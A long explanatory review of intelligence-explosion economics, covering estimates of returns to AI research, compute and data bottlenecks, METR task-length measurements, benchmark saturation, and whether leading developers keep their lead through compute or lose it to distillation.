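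Cunningham and colleagues then quantify the links, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They take the return to research to be 1, because efficiency, research staff and the stock of chips have all been roughly tripling every year. They base the next link on how ECI scores have risen with training compute across past models. They assume that doubling efficiency raises the score as much as doubling compute does, which is about 4.5 points. To sustain the loop, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so moving from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

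The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI made little difference to researchers' productivity at the start of that period and multiplied it by four at the end, as Anthropic's staff reported in their survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They think even this is too high, partly because the survey probably overstates the gain and researchers' labour is only one input to research. The loop would therefore be at most about 60% as strong as it needs to be.

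This conclusion would reverse if efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate, while research effort only tripled. The return to research would then be about 2.1 instead of 1, and each point would need to add only about 7%, so the observed 9% would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold, since the calculation leaves out the recent surge in the use of AI agents for research. Faster growth in effort would raise the requirement again.

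The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was quickly becoming more useful. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026 would have been just enough over the same 16 points, but the newer model they were using presumably scores higher. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, which is not the same as self-sustaining acceleration.

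The three-link condition also leaves out a second loop. Better software can make models cheaper to run, so a developer can use more of them for research even if the models are no smarter. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could make self-improvement accelerate when the main loop is too weak to do so alone, but they think it adds little at present. They cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, well before the returns from paying people levelled off.

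Meeting the condition would not guarantee that acceleration lasts or reaches every skill. If a piece of code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed, and further gains have to come from somewhere else. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also separate the narrow skills that improve AI research from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Models might get better at optimising code ever faster while still improving slowly at work that is harder to check.

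### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to how the Jones equation adds up researchers. The equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead describes AI research as a large set of tasks, all of which someone has to do. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute.

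An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI's share of the work takes almost no compute, but the project still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the same chips can't run any more AI researchers to do them. In the long run, the slower of the two limits overall progress, so each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1.

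Efficiency returns are defined like r, but for the cost of running models instead of training them. Tadepalli combines four estimates to get efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at leading developers grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives 1.07. This means each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain that would keep the loop going.

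Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete, a length that has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the distribution of METR's task lengths that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Only 46% of the growth in task length counts, since the rest came from additional compute. After allowing for how far one task can make up for another, Tadepalli puts the capability returns at 3.45. This means that with each doubling of cumulative research, the limit that human-only tasks place on research rises about 11-fold, when a doubling would be enough.

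That figure depends on METR's 96 tasks being representative of AI research. Most of them are well-defined software and research tasks. If much of a researcher's work is vaguer, AI will take it over more slowly, and the capability returns will be lower. Tadepalli's simulations allow for values from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range. Capability returns exceeded 1 in 85% of them and efficiency returns in 56%. An explosion occurred in the 49% where both exceeded 1. That share is close to half because the estimate of efficiency returns is close to 1, so nearly as many draws fall below the threshold as above it. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since different input ranges would have given a different share.

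Efficiency growth affects the model's results more than everything else in it combined. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Yet the published estimates of this growth that Tadepalli combines range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest estimate includes only improvements that help equally at every scale of compute, which made up 2.6-fold of a total gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023.

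The low estimate could apply if the number of chips stayed fixed, because methods that help only in ever larger training runs would then stop helping. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found so many of those methods because compute was growing, and would look for other kinds if it stopped growing. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could hold back research even if both conditions were met.

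Tadepalli's result is compatible with the finding that the loop is too weak today. Cunningham and colleagues measure how much a more capable model adds to research now, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli asks where recent trends would lead if they continued and AI took over an ever larger share of that work. The loop can be below the threshold in 2026 and pass it later, even if r stays the same.

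### Where Naam's estimate differs

Naam (2026), a futurist and science-fiction writer, concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the disagreement does not come from the equation. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15% divided by 9%). With their values for the other two links, the shortfall would be 5 to 10 times only if each ECI point added just 1.5% to 3% or so to research effort.

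Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate that link, based on spending instead of staff surveys, and it can produce such low numbers. Older data suggest that a model one ECI point better is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the existing one. If companies spend efficiently, those extra copies add to research in proportion to AI labour's share of the research budget. With 10% of the budget going on inference for research, each point adds 1.5% to 3% to research, the same range that Naam's estimate implies. Other combinations of inputs could give that range, but an inference share of around 10% is enough to explain it.

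Staff surveys probably overstate the gain. The spending method relies on old data about what better models are worth, and its result changes as budgets change. If a one-point gain is worth 30% more copies, the loop would reach the threshold once half of research spending went on inference, but if it is worth only 15% more, all of the spending would have to. Inference's share of research spending was probably small before coding agents became common, but OpenAI's reported figures suggest that it has risen steeply since.

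Naam's other reasons for doubt include the lack of any visible acceleration in AI progress, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a later essay on the blog that published Naam's piece. Naam was writing in September, before METR published its findings about Anthropic's unreleased models. The essay also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate their own model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because it means only that β is above zero, which all of these models already assume. An explosion depends on whether β is larger than λ.

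Better data on spending would narrow the gap between 9% and Naam's much lower figure. Developers know how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and inference, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the inference share.

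## What could make progress level off, and is it levelling off?

Even if r is above 1, an acceleration could stop because research needs things that better software does not supply. A developer might run short of chips for experiments, of good training data, or of people for the tasks that AI can't do. Training runs might take too long, and some algorithms might get about as good as they can be.

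### Too many researchers, too few chips

Researchers usually can't work out on paper whether a new training method will help, so they have to test it, and every test uses chips. If a million AI researchers shared today's chips, each would have very little computing power for testing ideas. They could waste less of it, but even with no waste they would eventually need more experiments for each discovery, because the easy discoveries would be gone.

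Economists describe this kind of limit with a constant-elasticity production function, or CES. It gives the pace of research Y in terms of compute K and research labour L:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α (alpha) is the importance of compute relative to labour, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0 the function becomes the Cobb–Douglas model, where extra labour always helps, though by less and less. When ρ is below zero, a fixed amount of compute caps the pace, however much labour there is.

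Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight, both start at 1, and ρ is −0.2. With compute fixed, the pace is (0.5 + 0.5 × L^−0.2)^−5, which is 1 at the start. As L grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, and the pace approaches 0.5^(1/−0.2), or 32. Unlimited researchers of unlimited ability could therefore make progress at most 32 times as fast. These are the speed-ups for other numbers of researchers and other values of ρ:

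| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

Epoch AI once used ρ = −0.4, based on an estimate for American manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon fizzle out. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

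Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Estimates of ρ over longer periods are also closer to zero, perhaps because companies reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks to do that.

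Davidson's next reply is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the number of such experiments has already fallen, and progress didn't slow. But if much of that progress came from larger training runs rather than new ideas, it shows little about how well researchers manage with few large experiments.

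Davidson also finds the ceilings implausibly low. With fixed chips, unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, stop the failing ones early, design the rest better and optimise every piece of software. Some improvements, such as better tools around a finished model, need few large experiments, and one such route would be enough. For these reasons, Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (compute times algorithmic efficiency) by 100,000 in under a year. The range for ρ is an informed judgement about what researchers could do, and nobody has measured it. Davidson adds that the choice between −0.2 and 0 matters little early on, which is right for a tenfold increase in labour, but at a thousandfold increase the two values give paces that differ by a factor of three.

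### What developers' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the relationship from AI companies' behaviour. They collected yearly figures on staff, wages, computing prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. A company that minimises its costs shifts towards whichever input has become cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how well one input replaces the other. This is usually measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). If σ is 2 and computing gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, the company uses about 2% more compute per employee. There is a ceiling if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

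The basic version of Whitfill and Wu's model gives σ = 2.58, so researchers could largely make up for missing compute. Their alternative version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The two versions disagree because the basic one counts raw computing power, while the alternative counts experiments the size of a frontier model. Suppose computing gets half as expensive relative to wages, and a company responds by using four times as much of it per employee. That looks like easy substitution, with σ = 2. But if the company's frontier models have also grown fourfold, a frontier-size experiment now costs twice as much relative to wages, and the company still runs as many per employee as before. It hasn't replaced the more expensive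 experiments with staff, so σ looks like 0. The real figures follow the same pattern. Computing became much cheaper, but frontier models grew even faster than prices fell, and compute took a growing share of spending. The basic version treats that growing share as a response to a falling price, while the alternative treats it as a response to a rising one.

It is hard to choose between the basic version and the alternative. If the basic version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have left σ about the same, and it didn't. But the alternative relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes in advance the number of frontier-size experiments, which the alternative is supposed to study. Using the wrong ratio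 wouldn't affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, so the ratio is very uncertain.

If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case a fixed team of human researchers would have produced one too. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

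Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from another decade of spending data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute its teams get, and see which teams make more progress. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

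### Gains that appear only at large scale

The need for large training runs could also hold progress back, because some algorithms bring substantial gains only at that scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions lay behind an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9 in small models. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

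The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. When this trend is extended to the compute of 2023, the switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and amount of data contributes a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Improvements that help equally at every scale contribute a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, well below the 6,930-fold total that Tadepalli used, though the part that doesn't depend on scale is the same in both.

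If this is right, AI training became thousands of times as efficient because of two very good ideas that yielded more as training runs grew each year, rather than thousands of small ones. Recent transformers appear to gain about 63% in efficiency a year when measured against an LSTM, but the same models have a constant twofold advantage when measured against a plain transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a shortage of compute limits self-improvement. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality above the level of compute adds nothing. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, and raising it from 100 to a million has no effect. Past that point, AI researchers could keep improving the algorithms, but the model would not become more capable without more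 chips.

Researchers without much compute might also miss these algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm of this kind can look mediocre in a small test, so the researchers may discard it.

The evidence comes from small models, the largest of which had 29 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Meta's Muse Glimmer. The 2023 figures come from extending the trend to training runs many thousands of times as large. The two big inventions would still account for most of the gain if the difference in how the designs scale were 25% larger or smaller than measured. But the study stops at 2023 and leaves out most of post-training.

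After weighing these findings in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a best guess that software efficiency, including post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. That is much faster than the threefold growth behind many estimates of r, and on its own it would make an explosion more likely. But those estimates also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than before, and gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software gain in one year, towards the lower end of Davidson's 10–40%.

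### Data

According to Epoch AI, models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, so scale can't explain all of the improvement. Better data probably explains part of it. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages, but now they filter and balance the text, add text written by other models, and build large collections of practice tasks with automatic checks. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

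Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT model with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but somebody has to train that model first, so it helps developers at the frontier less than those behind them.

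A shortage of data would slow progress on some skills much more than others, because some kinds of training data are easier to produce. Cunningham and colleagues consider filtering web text a one-time gain, but they expect fewer limits on practice tasks for post-training because AI systems can help design them. Developers can generate an almost endless supply of coding exercises with automatic tests, but they can't do the same for negotiation or hospital management, where someone has to wait for the result and people may disagree about whether it was good.

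### Work that AI can't do, and runs that take months

If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits how fast the whole can go. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If people have to do 20% of a project at their old speed, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. If they have to do only 5%, the limit is 20 times. The last few tasks left to automate therefore limit progress far more than their share of the work suggests.

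In METR's July 2026 experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, the AI agents' progress soon levelled off. Volunteers had spent two years making the training 33 times as fast, through 82 improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% had cost them about $2,500 in labour. METR then let six AI models work on a highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, but they were cheaper than people only up to a budget of $3,300 at most.

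The result comes from models that developers have since replaced, and the newer models in the test did clearly better than the older ones. Still, it suggests that a developer can't keep getting more research just by running the same agents for longer, because the agents eventually run out of new ideas to try.

Training time also limits the pace of progress. If a run takes three months and a developer can't use a model until its run has finished, each cycle of using one model to help build the next takes at least three months, however fast the research goes. In practice, runs overlap. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. Overlapping runs produce new models more often, but a run that starts before the previous one ends can't benefit from what the earlier model goes on to discover.

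Developers can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. According to estimates listed by Epoch AI, individual post-training methods usually improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times the original compute would. Long training runs therefore limit how quickly the largest improvements can follow each other, but developers can make smaller ones in between.

### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

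Progress could also accelerate for a while and then slow, or accelerate in only some areas. Cunningham and colleagues model both cases.

A growth spurt ends when code nears its maximum speed, but it can also end when AI has improved one part of a process and the other parts limit further gains. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. If that step becomes twice as efficient, the run needs 75% of its original compute. At ten times the efficiency it needs 55%, and at a thousand times, just over 50%. Even if progress on that step keeps accelerating, the whole run never becomes more than twice as efficient. The next spurt can't begin until AI can improve the other step.

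Short bursts of rapid progress are most likely where results can be checked quickly and with little compute. An agent can find out within minutes whether a piece of code runs faster, so it can try thousands of versions, but to find out whether a new model design is better, it may have to train a large model. A few months of rapid improvement in serving costs or code speed would therefore be weak evidence that AI research as a whole had begun to accelerate.

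In the other case, acceleration continues, but only in the narrow skills that improve algorithms, which are enough to keep the loop going. Mathematics, programming, games and some areas of chemistry might advance very quickly because their results are easy to check. Skills that depend on scarce data or long experience of messy situations might lag far behind. This acceleration would satisfy the condition for self-improvement but have only a weak effect on economic output.

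Progress might not stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a system trying to raise benchmark scores could find a way to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either would help with the skills that had lagged behind.

### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, Lambert thinks that several smaller frictions will together prevent a runaway acceleration. Lambert agrees that models already help to improve models, and expects large and socially disruptive changes within a few years. But a runaway acceleration also requires that each round of improvement be larger than the last and that little of the gain be lost to friction. Lambert expects enough loss that, in hindsight, progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

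Part of the loss arises because AI agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. During Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, a field called AutoML promised to automate model design, but it never changed the job.

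Lambert argues that more agents don't solve this. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four of them. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce the same ideas. People will also keep deciding who gets the chips. Companies may let agents run small optimisations by themselves, but are unlikely to commit billions of dollars' worth of computing to a project with nobody in charge.

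Lambert connects these frictions to the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's claim that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. According to the passage Lambert quotes, patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since.

Inventions do get harder to find, but β in the Jones equation already represents this effect, so it doesn't settle whether AI progress will level off. Patents per person show that each inventor found less as the easy inventions ran out, but not what happens when better technology also multiplies the number of inventors, which is what makes AI research different.

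The best reply to Lambert is METR's finding, eight months later, that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR also looked for shortages that might stop this and, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes, saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. METR was not very confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

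One doubling doesn't refute Lambert, though, because he predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step and pointed out that the start of every S-shaped curve looks exponential. People at Anthropic also still direct the work, much as he describes. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, summarising the study in a statement published by ETV Bharat, said that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that the pace could well increase further. If the pace doubles again without a larger increase in staff and chips, Lambert's case for straight-line progress will be very hard to defend.

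### Is progress already flattening?

People who say AI is levelling off may mean that models are improving more slowly than they used to. They may instead mean that benchmark scores have stopped rising or that each improvement takes more resources than the last, but neither of these is a slowdown.

Scores stop rising when a test becomes too easy. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. When its most difficult tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a revised version, including the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. No future model can score more than 2.4 points higher, so scores on this tier will stay nearly flat however much models improve.

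METR's measurements of task length are also nearly saturated. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the length of software tasks that models complete half the time rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Saturation hides acceleration as well as slowdown. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was double that of a model only two months older, but Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had really sped up.

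The length of the tasks that frontier models can complete shows no sign of levelling off within the range that METR's tests can measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023. Those rates amount to 3.6-fold and nearly sevenfold growth a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher says that forecasts for 2026 already looked much too conservative a month later. The older trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Mythos Preview reached 16 hours, the limit of what the tests can measure, in spring.

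In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, since an employee who failed at half their tasks would not be much use. That is a fair point about the models' usefulness, but it doesn't affect the trend much. METR finds very similar growth in the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, although those tasks are shorter.

### Rising costs and fast progress

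Improvements do cost more as models advance, but this isn't new. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, so a tenfold increase adds about 15. If neither software nor chip prices changed, a developer that had spent $100 million on a training run would need $1 billion for the next 15 points and $10 billion for the 15 after that. According to Cunningham and colleagues, returns to compute have looked close to this pattern, called logarithmic, over many orders of magnitude.

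Logarithmic returns don't slow progress as long as the inputs keep multiplying. Training compute has grown about four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or roughly tenfold every 18 months. That alone would add about 10 points every year, even though each point would take more compute than the last. If software efficiency also triples each year, the total is about 17 points a year. AI has progressed quickly for more than a decade while the compute needed for each gain has risen.

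How severe the diminishing returns look also depends on the measure. The index rises by a fixed amount each time compute multiplies by a given factor. The length of tasks AI can complete multiplies as well, and since 2023 it has grown faster than the long-run trend in training compute. Task length per unit of training compute has therefore been rising, mainly because of better methods. Neither measure is right for every user. A company that needs week-long projects done gains a lot when task length goes from one day to five, while someone who uses AI for short emails may not notice.

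Developers have been able to pay the rising costs because their other resources have also been multiplying. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course for eightfold growth in 2026. Investors still finance much of these companies' spending, but customers have not lost interest in the improvements.

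### Is there a true slowdown?

A true slowdown would show up as smaller yearly gains on a test where scores can still rise, despite similar growth in compute and staff. METR's Anthropic data come closest to such a test, and they suggest no slowdown, since the pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. The public evidence is less striking. Marcus, citing a chart by Naam, notes that Mythos Preview was not far off the existing ECI trend, but staying on trend isn't a slowdown.

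Some of the recent speed may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster growth in task length since 2024 to the use of reinforcement learning in post-training. Developers initially used little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute. It can't keep growing at that rate once it makes up a large share of the total, and the post predicts a return to a slower trend in 2026 or 2027. METR saw no sign of this slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026, but the forecast extends through 2027.

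The strongest evidence against the benchmark trends comes from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares these trends with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. The tasks that AI completes there are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted.

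Naam's data show that the benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a workplace, and perhaps how fast that is improving. METR partly acknowledges this, noting that its tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and that agents do worse on messier ones. But Naam's data still show growth, although less than a steep forecast predicted, and they cover only five months at one company. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, so some of the difference from METR's findings could also come from comparing different companies. Fast gains on well-specified tasks and slower gains in messy work fit a narrow acceleration and are hard to reconcile with a general plateau.

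Growth in compute is the source of progress most likely to end. If the stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be nearly 400 times as large after five years, and limits on electricity, investment or the size of the economy might prevent that. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If compute grew more slowly, the direct gains from larger training runs would shrink, and so would the software gains that depend on them. Progress would then have to come from methods that work well on a fixed stock of chips, which researchers have had little reason to look for so far.

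## Does the leading developer stay ahead?

Fast progress at the frontier gives one company a lasting lead only if rivals are slow to match each new level of capability. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were three to seven months behind the best closed ones on most measures, and the leading American developers were very close to each other. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its general index, against 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 50 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

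### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could. In *Hard Takeoff*, he argued that past economic growth was a poor guide because an AI system could rewrite the algorithms it uses to find improvements, which people have never been able to do with their own brains. Growth would be steady only if returns diminished at almost exactly the right rate. If they diminished faster, self-improvement would stall, and if they diminished more slowly, it would accelerate out of control. In a follow-up post, *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality*, he argued that the gains would stay inside one project because AI systems with different designs would find it hard to use each other's improvements, and a project growing fast enough would need only a short head start.

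Hanson expected improvements to spread, so that many projects would speed up together. In *Fund UberTool?* he imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are very good at improving each other. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself and use them to build better tools, until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor to fund it. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, but bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. In *Shared AI Wins*, he added that AI designs would probably converge, as those of most new technologies do, and that projects able to share parts would beat those that couldn't.

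Recent estimates of r suggest that progress would neither fizzle out nor run away across a wider range of values than Yudkowsky thought. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, a thousandfold gain still takes years, whether r is below the threshold at 0.7 or above it at 1.4. A rival a few months behind would have time to respond. Hanson has also been right about convergence so far, since nearly all frontier language models are variants of the transformer.

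But OpenAI and Anthropic now do part of what UberTool planned, by using their best models for research before selling them. Unlike UberTool, they need customers to help pay for chips, and selling access lets rivals learn from their models.

### What protects a lead and what erodes it

Compute is probably the leaders' biggest advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. With more compute, a developer can do larger training runs, try more experiments, and run more copies of its best model as researchers. It can also more easily find methods that work well only at large scale.

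Higher pay attracts researchers too. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. The large closed developers also have more business customers, who show them where their models fail on real work.

Ideas are harder to keep inside one company. Researchers publish papers, talk to each other and change employers, and outsiders can often work out a method from the finished product. In November 2020 Google's DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, which solved much of the problem of predicting protein shapes, and a small academic team came close to reproducing it within about seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, several other developers had reasoning models too within months. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with a tenth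 of the compute used for o1. Learning that something is possible also helps rivals, because they then know where to put their effort.

These spillovers help followers less than one might expect, because leaders can study followers' papers and open models just as easily, and researchers move in both directions. A follower that learns a new method on the day of its release may still need three months for a training run, while the leader keeps improving its own models. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas makes up for a tenfold difference in compute.

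### How distillation works

A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model. It writes a large set of questions and tasks, pays to send them to the stronger model, and collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. It discards answers that fail a check and trains its own model to produce the rest. That model learns from worked solutions it might otherwise have had to find by long trial and error.

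Strictly, distillation means training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. A paying customer usually sees only the teacher's text, but training on that text is enough to transfer a lot of ability, even between models with different designs. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that improvements would be hard to share between such models, at least while the leader sells access.

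DeepSeek showed how much ability can pass through text when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of R1. These are the results on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA), with model size given as the number of weights used for each token:

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
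| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests, so a single benchmark can make distillation look far more powerful than it is.

Training a model on another model's outputs, known as distillation, takes relatively little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, compared with the trillions used in a model's initial training. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens from Claude.

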